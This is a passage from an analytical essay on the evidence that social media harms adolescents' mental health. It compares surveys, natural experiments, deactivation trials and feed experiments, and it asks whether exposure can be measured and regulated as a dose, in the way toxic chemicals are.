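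Neither number is enough to establish what causes what. The teenagers in Kelly's study reported their hours of use and their symptoms at the same time. Depression may lead a girl to stay in her room with her phone, or trouble at home may cause both the depression and the phone use.

Cohort studies can at least show whether social media use or symptoms came first. After Babel cites a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted more anxiety and depression later. In another large American cohort, a rise in children's use preceded a rise in depression, while earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. But Qiqi Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester over three school years and found that heavier use did not lead to more symptoms a year later. Haidt's critics emphasize null results in large samples, as in Techdirt's *Two Major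 Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026).

Reviews of these studies have the same weaknesses as the studies themselves. The academics who worked for DSIT found seven systematic reviews and rated only one as high quality. They agreed that teenagers who spend more time on social media report slightly worse mental health, and that the extra use may come before the worse mental health. In March 2026 Samantha Teague and colleagues published a larger synthesis, limited to studies that followed children over time, and two psychologists disagreed about it in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*. Orben thought it strengthened the claim that social media might cause harm, though most of the pooled studies had not used methods that could establish this. Chris Ferguson of Stetson University said that screen time predicted perhaps 1 per cent of mental health outcomes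 or less, which could be noise.

### When Facebook and broadband arrived

A natural experiment uses an accident of timing or geography in place of random assignment. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in batches. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the dates to a national survey of students' health. They compared how students' answers changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how they changed over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. If students at the first colleges had always been gloomier, or if students everywhere were becoming gloomier, the comparison would cancel that out. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.)

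Whole campuses received Facebook at once and nearly everybody was new to it, so this study comes closer than any trial to the mass adoption that people worry about. Its result depends on nothing else having changed at the same colleges at the same time. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) points out that Facebook had no news feed in those years. The harm therefore did not come from a recommender system or infinite scroll, and the study lends little support to a rule against either.

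Other economists have studied the effects of social media by tracking the spread of fast internet connections. After Babel cites work from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened as broadband arrived, especially among girls and young women. Some of these studies counted hospital diagnoses or suicides, which do not depend on questionnaire answers. But broadband also brought games, pornography and streamed television, so the studies are better evidence of harm from the internet than from social media in particular. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that the method works only if broadband affected people through social media alone, and that networks do not reach places at random.

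### Deactivation experiments

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay or ask randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a time. Allcott and colleagues ran the largest one, in partnership with Meta, before the 2020 American election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27 per cent could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so the trial measured the effect of five extra weeks. Afterwards, participants in both groups reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

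People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of the three answers, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Instagram result looks significant on its own (p = 0.016), but it missed the team's threshold after they adjusted for having tested dozens of outcomes, most of them political.

These effects are small, equivalent on average across the questions to four people in a hundred moving up one step, say from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook effect is about a fifth of what psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy achieve in trials. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by more, 0.111 standard deviations, which fits the common worry about young women. But the team had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

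The researchers tracked phone use among more than a quarter of the participants. Those who left Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, and those who left Facebook cut their phone use by only nine minutes a day. The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and whatever else people opened in its place, as if a toxicologist had tested one solvent by substituting another. The volunteers were also unusual, since fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited took part.

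Researchers who pool the smaller trials disagree about the overall result. According to After Babel, the 32 trials in a 2025 meta-analysis by Burnell and colleagues produced "substantial" declines in depression and anxiety. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, lists work by Burnell among the evidence that critics cite for small effects. Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had combined trials lasting a day, when people may simply be missing their phones, with trials lasting weeks.

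The latest results partly support the sceptics. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which researchers told some of the participants to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The instruction did not improve their mental health, but the vast majority of those asked to cut back went over the limit. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about the effect of telling people to use social media less than about the effect of actually using it less.

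### Trials with teenagers

The public debate is about teenagers, but almost none of this evidence comes from them. Academics working for DSIT found no experiment that had reduced healthy adolescents' social media use to see whether they felt better.

The department has since paid for a pilot, described in Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026). In May 2026 teenagers aged 13 to 17 from 309 families tried a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or removing the apps, while a fourth group changed nothing. Families reported better sleep, mood and concentration. Sleep improved most consistently under the curfew. Teenagers who removed the apps often felt cut off because their friends were still using them.

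Savanta allocated participants to groups by preference, let them switch and relied on self-reported results, and it says that the study cannot establish cause. The pilot did have a control group, although Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at Surrey, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews* that it did not. Because allocation was not random, differences in results between the groups could come from differences between the people in them.

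The IRL Trial, a randomised trial in Bradford that Orben helps to lead, should be much more informative. It restricts social media for entire school classes, so that a pupil's classmates are restricted too. It had no results as of July 2026. Schools that restrict phones provide some indirect evidence. According to DSIT, these restrictions fairly consistently reduce bullying and screen time during the school day, but their effect on mental health is less clear.

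### Experiments on what the feed shows

Other trials keep people on the platform but change their feed. Around the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, again with Meta's help, gave some of about 23,000 Facebook users a chronological feed for three months. Facebook's usual ranking showed people more uncivil posts and more posts from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did, but less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources. The change barely affected users' political attitudes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues find that the Meta trials consistently changed what people saw but had little effect on their views.

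Later trials on X have found some effects on attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to push hostile partisan posts down people's feeds for ten days in 2024, and participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. If that holds for other effects, trials that remove a feature will miss harm it has already done.

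These trials were mainly about adults' politics, so they reveal little about depressed 13-year-olds. Their design is still useful because a regulator is more likely to require changes to a feed than to ban Instagram, and experiments on ranking test such changes.

### What companies and coroners have seen

Meta also ran its own test in 2020, code-named Project Mercury, which lawsuits later revealed. According to After Babel, people who stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. One Meta researcher warned that keeping the findings secret would look like the behaviour of tobacco companies, and it also resembles DuPont's handling of its rat studies. Meta never published the work and has said that it stopped the project because the method was flawed. Staff had objected that bad press about the company might have influenced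 participants' answers. The same objection applies to every deactivation experiment, because participants know they have stopped using the platform.

In Meta's internal surveys, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body-image problems worse, and one in five said it made them better. These are the girls' own explanations for their feelings, and they may be right.

An inquest can examine a single death in far more detail than a survey can. Evidence at the inquest into Molly Russell's death showed that she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that about 2,100 of them concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". This is good evidence that she was exposed to the material and that there was a plausible way for it to harm her. The inquest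 could not establish how she would have fared without Instagram, or how many others saw similar posts and survived.

Meta's own research found that most clinicians think social media worsens depression and anxiety, but this is weak evidence that it does. Depression is common, so a psychiatrist whose teenage patients nearly all use Instagram will see many depressed users even if Instagram is harmless. By contrast, doctors were able to discover thalidomide's harm from case reports because the limb defects it caused were otherwise so rare that a few cases stood out.

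### Why observational studies and trials disagree

Surveys and natural experiments tend to find more harm from social media than randomised trials do. The obvious explanation is confounding, which randomisation removes. To check this, Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own trial data and got estimates that differed from the trial's in directions they could not have predicted.

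Bak-Coleman and colleagues think trials can mislead too, because removing one person from a network does not show what the network does to everyone. They imagine engineers who suspect that surges in demand cause blackouts. The engineers send a surge to a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates, and nothing happens. When they try it on a great many substations, the whole grid fails, including the control group, so the groups again show no difference. Both times the engineers would wrongly conclude that surges are harmless.

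A trial that assigns social media users to treatments individually breaks what statisticians call the "stable unit treatment value assumption", that one participant's result does not depend on what happens to the others. The assumption holds for rats in separate cages but not for teenagers in the same school. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no trial that had assigned a person's whole circle of friends and family to the same treatment.

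Felton writes the distinction down. If $Y_i$ is the distress of person $i$, then

$$\text{local effect} = Y_i(\text{only } i \text{ quits}) - Y_i(\text{nobody quits})$$

$$\text{global effect} = Y_i(\text{everyone quits}) - Y_i(\text{nobody quits})$$

Trials estimate the effect of individuals quitting social media, but critics are talking about the effect of its widespread use. A girl who quits alone may still see posts on her friends' phones, be affected by their low mood, or miss the plans they make online.

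A hypothetical example shows how much more a girl can benefit when everyone quits Instagram than when she quits alone. Suppose that using Instagram adds 0.20 standard deviations to her distress, having friends who use it adds 0.10, and being the only one without it adds 0.15 through loneliness. While everyone uses it, these effects add 0.30 to her distress. If she alone quits, she avoids the 0.20 but gains the 0.15, so the total falls to 0.25. A trial of individual quitting would measure a benefit of 0.05. If everyone quit, the benefit would be 0.30, six times as large.

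But a trial's result would also be 0.05 if only her own use affected her, and then a general ban would help her by just 0.05. The result would again be 0.05 if her own use harmed her by 0.05 but her friends' use benefited her by 0.10, because they organise parties there. In that case, a ban would leave her worse off. The argument about networks shows that small trial results do not rule out a large harm, but it is not evidence that the large harm exists. Felton says that he is defending Haidt's hypothesis against one objection, not endorsing it outright.

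There is some evidence that loneliness is part of the harm. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted payment to leave TikTok or Instagram while others stayed, yet many would have preferred that nobody at their university used them.

Another limitation of the trials is that they measure the effects of quitting for a few weeks after years of use, whereas Haidt's claim is about the effects of joining at 11 or 12 and staying for years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this with asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. Their French would be as good as ever, but nobody would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. The researchers add that a two-week trial of giving up cigarettes would suggest that smoking keeps people slim and calm.

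This objection matters most for loneliness, social comparison and polarisation, because they depend on other people. It matters less for lost sleep. If a boy stays up until 2am watching videos, a trial that takes the phone out of his bedroom should detect the harm to his sleep, whatever his friends do.

### How much a small average matters

People could accept an effect of 0.05 standard deviations and still disagree about whether it matters. Suppose that distress among teenagers follows a bell curve and that 10 per cent of them lie above a clinical cut-off, which puts the cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If social media raises every teenager's distress by 0.05 standard deviations, the cut-off is only 1.23 above the new average, and 10.9 per cent of teenagers lie above it, which is 9,000 more in every million.

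The calculation assumes that the effect is causal, that it is the same for everyone, that the spread of scores stays as it was, and that crossing the line corresponds to being ill. The second assumption is the least likely. An average of 0.05 can come from quite different patterns:

| Effect on distress | Share above the cut-off |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Everyone 0.05 worse | 10.9% |
| One in ten 0.5 worse, the rest unaffected | 11.2% |
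| Half 0.3 worse, half 0.2 better | 11.6% |

The last two rows assume that the harm falls on people regardless of how distressed they already were. The numbers would be higher if it fell mainly on people near the cutoff for distress, and would hardly change if it fell only on the most cheerful. An average therefore does not show how many people are badly hurt, which is one reason the two camps fail to address each other's arguments.

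Chemical regulators act on small average effects. The two IQ points that EPA used to set its limit for lead are about 0.13 standard deviations, since IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15. But EPA had cohort studies from several countries that found effects in the same direction, and a supporting experiment on monkeys. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is also easy to produce by accident. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, four people in a hundred could produce it by choosing a slightly more positive answer because they thought quitting should have helped them. Giving the control group a week off makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

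### Two readings of the whole

Haidt and colleagues argue that accounts from young people, parents and company insiders, along with surveys, cohort studies, trials and natural experiments, all indicate harm, and that it would be odd if they were all wrong. Elagali and colleagues propose the same remedy for plastics. It works to the extent that the different kinds of evidence have unrelated weaknesses, and some do. Hospital records do not depend on the moods of people filling in questionnaires, and people in trials did not choose their own group. But teenagers, parents and clinicians have all read the same headlines, and differences between families can bias both surveys and cohort studies.

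Sceptics think the effects found in the same literature are too small and inconsistent to explain what has happened to teenagers. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had searched for large effects and found no associations, small ones or mixed ones, and that young people who are already struggling may use social media more. She also worries that blaming phones will distract from other causes. Przybylski thinks Haidt lacks the evidence for his extraordinary claims. Ferguson (2026) goes furthest, writing in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* that time on social media has "basically zero" predictive value once researchers control for personality, family and school.

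The sceptics also have an answer to the argument about networks. In 2023 Matti Vuorre and Przybylski compared the spread of Facebook across 72 countries with surveys of nearly a million people, and found no sign that well-being fell as more of the population joined. The study provides evidence at the scale Felton asks for, but it is purely observational. It also covers people of all ages from 15 up, so it could easily miss harm to young girls.

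The evidence so far favours the sceptics on national trends. Nobody has shown that social media caused most of the decline in teenagers' mental health, and Felton notes that economic troubles may have contributed. Haidt's claim that the products hurt a lot of children is better supported, since epidemiology isn't needed to show that blackmail and sexual approaches harm them. The two sides also disagree less about sleep. The *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* reports that in 2024 the US National Academies of Sciences reached no verdict on social media's overall effect on young people, but found consistent evidence that it harms their sleep, and poor sleep damages mental health.

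Britain's planned social media ban for under-16s will be a nationwide test. Researchers will study it using two decades of data, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026). The study will involve more than 300,000 young people, according to Manga (2026) in *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens*. If children obey the ban, they will quit together, which avoids the problem of studying one child who quits alone. But if the law reaches every British child under 16 at the same time, the researchers will have no unaffected group of the same age and country to compare them with.

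## Whether exposure to a platform can be measured as a dose

A legal limit on exposure to social media requires a unit of exposure, although a ban for all children under 16 does not. The EPA could set an air standard for lead because instruments can measure how much lead is in a cubic metre of air. Researchers have measured exposure to platforms by counting hours, sessions and posts, and some now want to count contact with design features too.

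### Hours of use

Most studies measure exposure in hours because people can report them in a questionnaire, but those reports are inaccurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) compared self-reported use of phones and other digital media with logs. The correlation was 0.38, so each measure accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in the other. The average report came within 5 per cent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Half of the other 46 were too high and half were too low, so no standard correction would fix them.

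Random errors of this size make a real effect look smaller. If the true correlation between use and depression were 0.26, a survey with such errors would show about 0.10 (0.26 × 0.38). The errors also make a threshold look like a gradual slope, because some of the teenagers who report three hours really spend one.

The errors in self-reports may not be random, though. An app on the phones of 495 American adolescents logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media a day, according to *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*. The adolescents' own reports for the past year averaged 1.44 hours. Only those past-year reports were correlated with internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood. The correlation was weak and may be due to chance, or surveys may partly measure how teenagers who are unhappy see their own habits.

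Phones already keep usage logs, which avoid this problem. For *Smartphone use in a large US adult population*, Winbush, McDuff and colleagues (2025) worked with Google to log the phones of 10,099 adults for up to four weeks. The median participant spent 42.7 minutes a day on social apps. Overall, use of those apps was not associated with mood in the same week or the next. The study measured use much better than most studies of teenagers do, but it included only adults and followed them for a short time.

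Even a perfect log of hours leaves out what the person was doing. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), 479 Dutch teenagers kept a diary for 100 days and copied their minutes of use from their phones' screen-time data. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects on well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none. Adding an hour of WhatsApp to an hour of TikTok is therefore a bit like counting a gram of salt and a gram of arsenic as two grams of the same substance. A total of hours also doesn't show the time of day, which matters if the harm comes through lost sleep.

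### Sessions, posts and features

TikTok users can ask the company for a file listing every video it delivered to them and when. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, collected these files from 103 people aged 16 to 38. Among those who said they "sometimes" used TikTok in the past month, one had received 99 videos and another 19,526.

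The researchers counted a session as over after a gap of five minutes, and called any session longer than an hour "binge scrolling". There is no standard threshold, so they chose what they described as a "sensible sounding boundary". Counting sessions also gives a glance at a message the same weight as a 50-minute scroll. The advantage of notifications over hours and sessions is that the company sends them, so a regulator could count them at the source, like emissions from a chimney, though the count would not show whether anyone looked at them.

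The same files would let a researcher count videos about dieting or self-harm, which comes closer to what worried the coroner in Molly Russell's case. But someone would have to classify thousands of videos, and a delivered video may have been on the screen for only half a second. The effect also depends on the viewer, since a dieting video that bores one girl may endanger another who is recovering from anorexia.

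Some researchers measure how people use social media instead of how much. *Time Out*, a review of such measures, reports that "problematic" use was associated with lower well-being in six studies, while the findings for general use and for interacting with others were mixed. But questionnaires on problematic use cover symptoms of compulsion, which is itself one of the alleged harms, so they measure a possible effect of exposure instead of the exposure itself. Parry and colleagues found that scores on these questionnaires had a correlation of only 0.25 with logged use.

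Exposure to a design feature is even harder to measure. Everyone on TikTok gets infinite scroll, so hours of exposure to infinite scroll are the same as hours on TikTok. To separate the two, researchers have to switch the feature off for some users, as they did with Facebook's algorithmic feed when they gave some users a chronological one. Such experiments compare people with and without the feature, but they don't measure exposure as a dose.

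### Harm plotted against hours

For want of anything better, the published curves use self-reported hours. They do not agree on a shape.

Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, asked London pupils aged 11 and 12 about their use of sites such as Facebook and Instagram, and gave them a depression questionnaire about two years later. The comparison group reported half an hour a day or less:

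| Daily use at 11–12 | Odds ratio for clinically significant depression | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31–59 minutes | 0.99 | 0.68–1.46 |
| 1–2 hours | 1.10 | 0.78–1.55 |
| 3 hours or more | 1.70 | 1.19–2.42 |

The researchers suggest that this may be a threshold at about three hours. But the questionnaire's options jumped from "1–2 h" to "3–4 h", so the study could hardly have detected a threshold at two and a half. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that one to two hours might raise the odds by half. A steady increase also fitted the data, with odds 16 per cent higher for each extra 1.31 hours.

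*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,195 children in Melbourne with annual surveys. Teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 a year later than those who used it for less than one hour. Among those who used it for one to two hours, the excess was only about 0.7. *Time Spent on Social Media and Risk of Depression in Adolescents* (Liu, Kamper-DeMarco and colleagues, 2022) found no threshold. Its pooled curve is a straight line, with the odds of depression 13 per cent higher for each extra hour, but it rests on five studies.

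Other curves are U-shaped. Ben Singh and colleagues studied 100,991 Australian pupils, and HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* gives the figures. Among girls in grades 7 to 9, the heaviest users had 3.13 times the odds of low well-being that moderate users had. Among boys in grades 10 to 12, non-users had 3.00 times the odds that moderate users had. The moderate range, which press coverage called a sweet spot, was very broad. Salahi, in *How much social media is 'OK' for kids*, explains that the study counted only use between 3pm and 6pm on weekdays, and that "moderate" meant anything up to 12.5 hours a week. That window contains 15 hours a week, so a child could use TikTok for most of it, and all evening too, and still count as moderate.

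In *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026) used a survey of more than 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls' average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 6.40 among non-users, 6.71 among those who browsed for less than an hour a day and 6.07 among those who browsed for more than seven hours. Boys' satisfaction barely varied with use. The gap between the lightest and heaviest users among girls was 0.46 standard deviations in Britain and Ireland but only 0.10 in the Middle East and North Africa. The dose-response curve for benzene is not expected to differ between countries in this way.

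### When people choose their own dose

Teenagers, unlike laboratory rats, choose their own dose. If depression leads to more scrolling, the curve will rise even when scrolling is harmless.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers are depressed for reasons unrelated to social media. If 20 per cent of the depressed teenagers and 10 per cent of the others spend over three hours a day on it, there are 20 + 90 = 110 heavy users. About 18 per cent of them are depressed, compared with 9 per cent of the remaining 890 teenagers. Heavy users are therefore about twice as likely to be depressed, even though social media caused none of the depression.

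Selection can also raise the light-use end of the curve. In a survey of Chinese medical trainees described in *Prevalence of Social Media Addiction and Associations With Usage Patterns*, those who used social media for an hour a day or less had worse mental health than moderate users, but they also had more night shifts and more money trouble. A teenager without friends may likewise have little reason to open Snapchat. Selection at both ends could produce a U-shaped curve even if social media had no effect on mental health.

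Researchers try to remove the problem by adjusting for earlier symptoms. When Shen and colleagues adjusted for emotional and peer problems at age 11, along with sex and family background, the odds ratio for the heaviest users fell from 2.07 to 1.70. The association remained when they left out children who already had such problems. They still could not rule out that bad sleepers spend more time online.

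Another approach is to compare children with themselves over time. *Social media use and depressive symptoms during early adolescence* (2025) found that in the American cohort, a rise in a child's use preceded a rise in depression, while differences in use between children did not predict depression. This is decent evidence against reverse causation, but it makes a limit in hours harder to justify, because the limit would be the same for every child and depression was linked to a child's departure from his or her own average.

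Randomised trials avoid the problem, and *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* pools several. But a trial that compares usual use with one lower level cannot establish a dose-response curve. Researchers would have to assign teenagers to different levels of use, perhaps none, one, two and four hours a day, and keep them there. When researchers told young adults to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day, most exceeded the limit.

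### An attempt at a limit

It is still worth trying to work out a reference dose for hours of use. In the London data, the highest level of use without a significant increase in depression is one to two hours. Its midpoint, 90 minutes, can serve as the point of departure. The subjects were human, so the factor of 10 for animals drops out and leaves only the factor of 10 for differences between people:

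$$\frac{90 \text{ minutes a day}}{10} = 9 \text{ minutes a day}$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the 90-minute limit depends on choosing depression as the harm. In the Melbourne study, poor well-being was already more common at one to two hours, by 3.3 cases per 100, so using it as the harm puts the no-effect level under an hour and lowers the limit to about three minutes. Self-harm showed no clear pattern across levels of use, so it can't be used to calculate a limit. If the harm is lower scores on reading and memory tests, even an hour a day is too much, judging by an American cohort of over 6,500 summarised in epocrates' *Social media use in early adolescence linked to small but significant*.

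A regulator that assumed a straight-line relationship between hours of use and risk, with no threshold, would still have to decide how much extra depression is tolerable, as EPA did when it chose a loss of two IQ points for lead. If 14 per cent of teenagers would be depressed without social media, and each daily hour of use raises the odds by 13 per cent, as Liu and colleagues estimate, then one extra case in 100 corresponds to about 40 minutes a day, and one in 1,000 to about four minutes.

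Chemical regulators also disagree about which effects count, as the European and German agencies did over BPA. But both agencies were assessing the same molecule, whereas an hour of social media is a different exposure for each user. Van der Wal and colleagues found mostly or entirely negative effects in 60 per cent of the teenagers they studied, and mixed effects in another 13.6 per cent. They cite an earlier study in which social media lowered well-being for 28 per cent of adolescents and raised it for 26 per cent.

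This undermines the uncertainty factor, because dividing by 10 to protect sensitive people assumes that nobody is harmed by getting less of the chemical. If older boys who use no social media do worse because they use none, a limit of nine minutes could hurt them. In that case, vitamin A would be a better model than a solvent, since people need some of it but too much is toxic. Nutritionists set an upper limit for vitamin A, but they cannot apply safety factors so large that the limit falls below what the body needs.

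Platforms have also changed since researchers measured their use. The London pupils reported their use between 2014 and 2016, before TikTok reached Britain, so a limit based on their answers would apply to feeds they never saw. In the Melbourne cohort, the association was strongest at ages 12 and 13. All the participants were born at about the same time, so they were 12 and 13 in 2015 and 2016, and 17 and 18 during the pandemic. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of being younger from the effect of using the Instagram of 2015, which weakens its apparent support for protecting younger children.

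### The digital exposome

Some researchers would give up on a single unit of exposure. Epidemiologists use the word "exposome" for everything in the environment that a person encounters from conception to death. In *The Digital Exposome* (May 2026), Petit and Vuillerme proposed extending it to all exposures from digital technology. They sort these into three domains: conditions that affect whole societies, such as the way algorithms select content; a person's own exposures, such as screen time or cyberbullying; and internal responses of the body and mind, including stress and disturbed sleep.

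Their practical suggestions are sensible. They want studies to share a standard set of measures, including phone unlocks, app categories and late-night use, taken from device logs and combined with questions about what the person was doing. They also acknowledge that such detailed records can identify people and that current rules for handling exposome data are inadequate.

The scheme is seriously flawed as a basis for regulation because it counts lost sleep as part of the exposure, when a regulator needs to know whether exposure causes lost sleep. The proposal, a viewpoint article with no dose-response curves of its own, cites risk scores that explained much of the variation in adolescents' mental health. But those scores included cyberbullying and addictive use, which are already harms or close to them. Better logs would reduce the errors in reported hours, but an hour of use would still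 not be equivalent from one person to another.

### Rules that need no dose

A rule against autoplay could work like the Delaney Clause, which barred carcinogenic food additives at any dose. Regulators would need evidence that autoplay does harm, which a trial could supply by switching it off for some users, but they wouldn't have to work out how many minutes of autoplay a 13-year-old can tolerate. For a cap of 20 notifications a day, they would have to justify the choice of 20.

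Without a dose, a regulator would know that autoplay is a hazard but not whether removing it would help thousands of children or a handful. If a trial showed that autoplay delays sleep by ten minutes on average, the regulator could multiply that by the number of users to roughly estimate the benefit of removing it. Not knowing the benefit matters less for autoplay, since users can start the next video with a tap, than for a feature such as private messaging, which teenagers would miss.

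## The argument that behavioural harms differ from toxic ones

Better logs would make a dose of social media easier to measure, but opponents of chemical-style regulation think some of the difficulty comes from the kind of harm involved. Their case has five parts, though few of them make all five at once. They argue that a solvent damages one liver much as it damages another, whereas whether a video hurts depends on the viewer. People choose their exposure to videos but not to lead. Psychologists define the harm with questionnaires and diagnoses, and people change when they hear about the diagnoses. An app's effect on one girl depends on whether her friends use it. Platforms also carry speech and friendship, while a contaminant carries nothing that anyone wants. On this view, harm is not a property of a platform in the way that toxicity is a property of benzene, and regulators are wrong to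 look for such a property.

### Harm that user and platform produce together

Howell compares platforms with toys. A small part that breaks off a toy does about the same damage to any young child who swallows it, so one warning works for all of them. Howell calls this kind of system "complicated", a term from the Cynefin framework for systems that behave predictably even if they have many parts. A platform is "complex" because two people can have the same encounter with it and be affected differently. A video about food may trigger someone with an eating disorder and do nothing to anyone else. Howell adds that the company cannot reasonably know in advance which viewers a video will harm, and that a ban to protect one group takes something away from the other.

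Psychologists have found a good deal of evidence for this argument. *Connected but at Risk*, a review, describes harm as more likely when susceptible teenagers, such as those who already have symptoms or tend to brood, use social media in particular ways, such as comparing their looks with other people's. If so, studies that treat all users and all hours of use alike would find very little.

But the harm from a chemical also depends on the person. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered* (Varshavsky, Rayasam and colleagues, 2023) reports that smokers are about 20 times as susceptible as non-smokers to lung cancer from arsenic. People with hepatitis are 10 to 30 times as susceptible to liver cancer from aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on nuts and grain. Poverty and psychological stress can also make people more vulnerable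 to chemicals, so even toxicology cannot fully separate physical from psychological causes of harm. Aflatoxin is still considered dangerous, even though these cancers depend on both the person and the substance.

When two causes produce a harm together, the blame also cannot be divided into separate shares. Suppose that 40 in every 1,000 vulnerable girls who see many dieting videos develop an eating disorder, compared with 10 in every 1,000 vulnerable girls who see none and 5 in every 1,000 girls who are not vulnerable, whatever they watch. Removing the videos would prevent 30 of the 40 cases, and removing the vulnerability would prevent 35. These add up to more than 40 because many of the cases need both causes, so either remedy would prevent them. Proving that vulnerability accounts for 35 cases therefore does not reduce the 30 that removing the videos would prevent.

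Mbioh (2025), in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, comes close to this view. Mbioh would treat features such as autoplay as "risk multipliers" that act on existing vulnerability. Some people use social media compulsively to cope with loneliness or depression, and changing the design will do little for them without counselling and company. So Mbioh wants both design changes and personal support, which seems right if design and vulnerability both contribute to the harm.

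Howell's claim that physiology is "generally predictable" is also too strong. Regulators conventionally use a factor of 10 to allow for differences between people, which Varshavsky and colleagues think is too small. They cite a World Health Organization programme that combined data on how people process chemicals and how their tissues respond. Keeping the share of people harmed to 1 per cent might require a factor as high as 42, and most of the data came from healthy adults. California used a factor of 60 for benzene, largely because some workers' genes made them much more sensitive. Psychological responses may vary even more, but that variation can't be measured without a unit of dose.

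A better version of Howell's point is that people differ in the direction of the effect as well as its size, but even this depends on the app. In the Dutch diary study by van der Wal and colleagues, time on Snapchat was linked to feeling closer to friends for 71.5 per cent of its users. TikTok had a positive effect on fewer than 5 per cent of its users for any of the three outcomes. The teenagers reported each day's use and mood on the same evening, so bad days may have led to scrolling as well as scrolling to bad days. Still, the objection that a restriction would deprive the people who benefit looks much stronger for Snapchat than for TikTok.

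### Whether a company can know who is susceptible

Eating disorders are an unfortunate example for Howell to choose, because researchers have studied what the feed shows to people who have them or may be at risk. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed an internal Meta study of posts that dwelt on bodies, judged them or touched on disordered eating. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. Such posts made up 10.5 per cent of what was seen by the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3 per cent for the others, according to tech360.tv's *Internal Meta Research Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content*. If all the teenagers saw the same number of posts, those 223, about a fifth of the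 group, received 43 per cent of this material.

TikTok's feed seems to do something similar. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, examined 1.03 million videos that the app delivered in a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* reports that those with disorders got 335 per cent more dieting videos.

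Neither study establishes that the posts made anyone ill. Meta's researchers stressed this themselves, according to The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta*. Girls who already feel bad about their bodies may search for such posts or linger over them. But that is still a problem for Howell's argument, because the recommender system records who lingers and gives those people more, without needing a diagnosis. A feed can therefore concentrate exposure on the people most likely to be hurt by it, whereas arsenic in a water supply reaches smokers and non-smokers alike.

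A company could also learn something about which users are at risk. *Changing or stable?* offers a first estimate that lasting personal factors may explain about half of the variation in how social media affects adolescents' well-being and self-esteem. If so, susceptible teenagers would tend to stay susceptible. But people may not want Meta to keep a list of girls with probable eating disorders, and a safer default for everybody would make such a list unnecessary.

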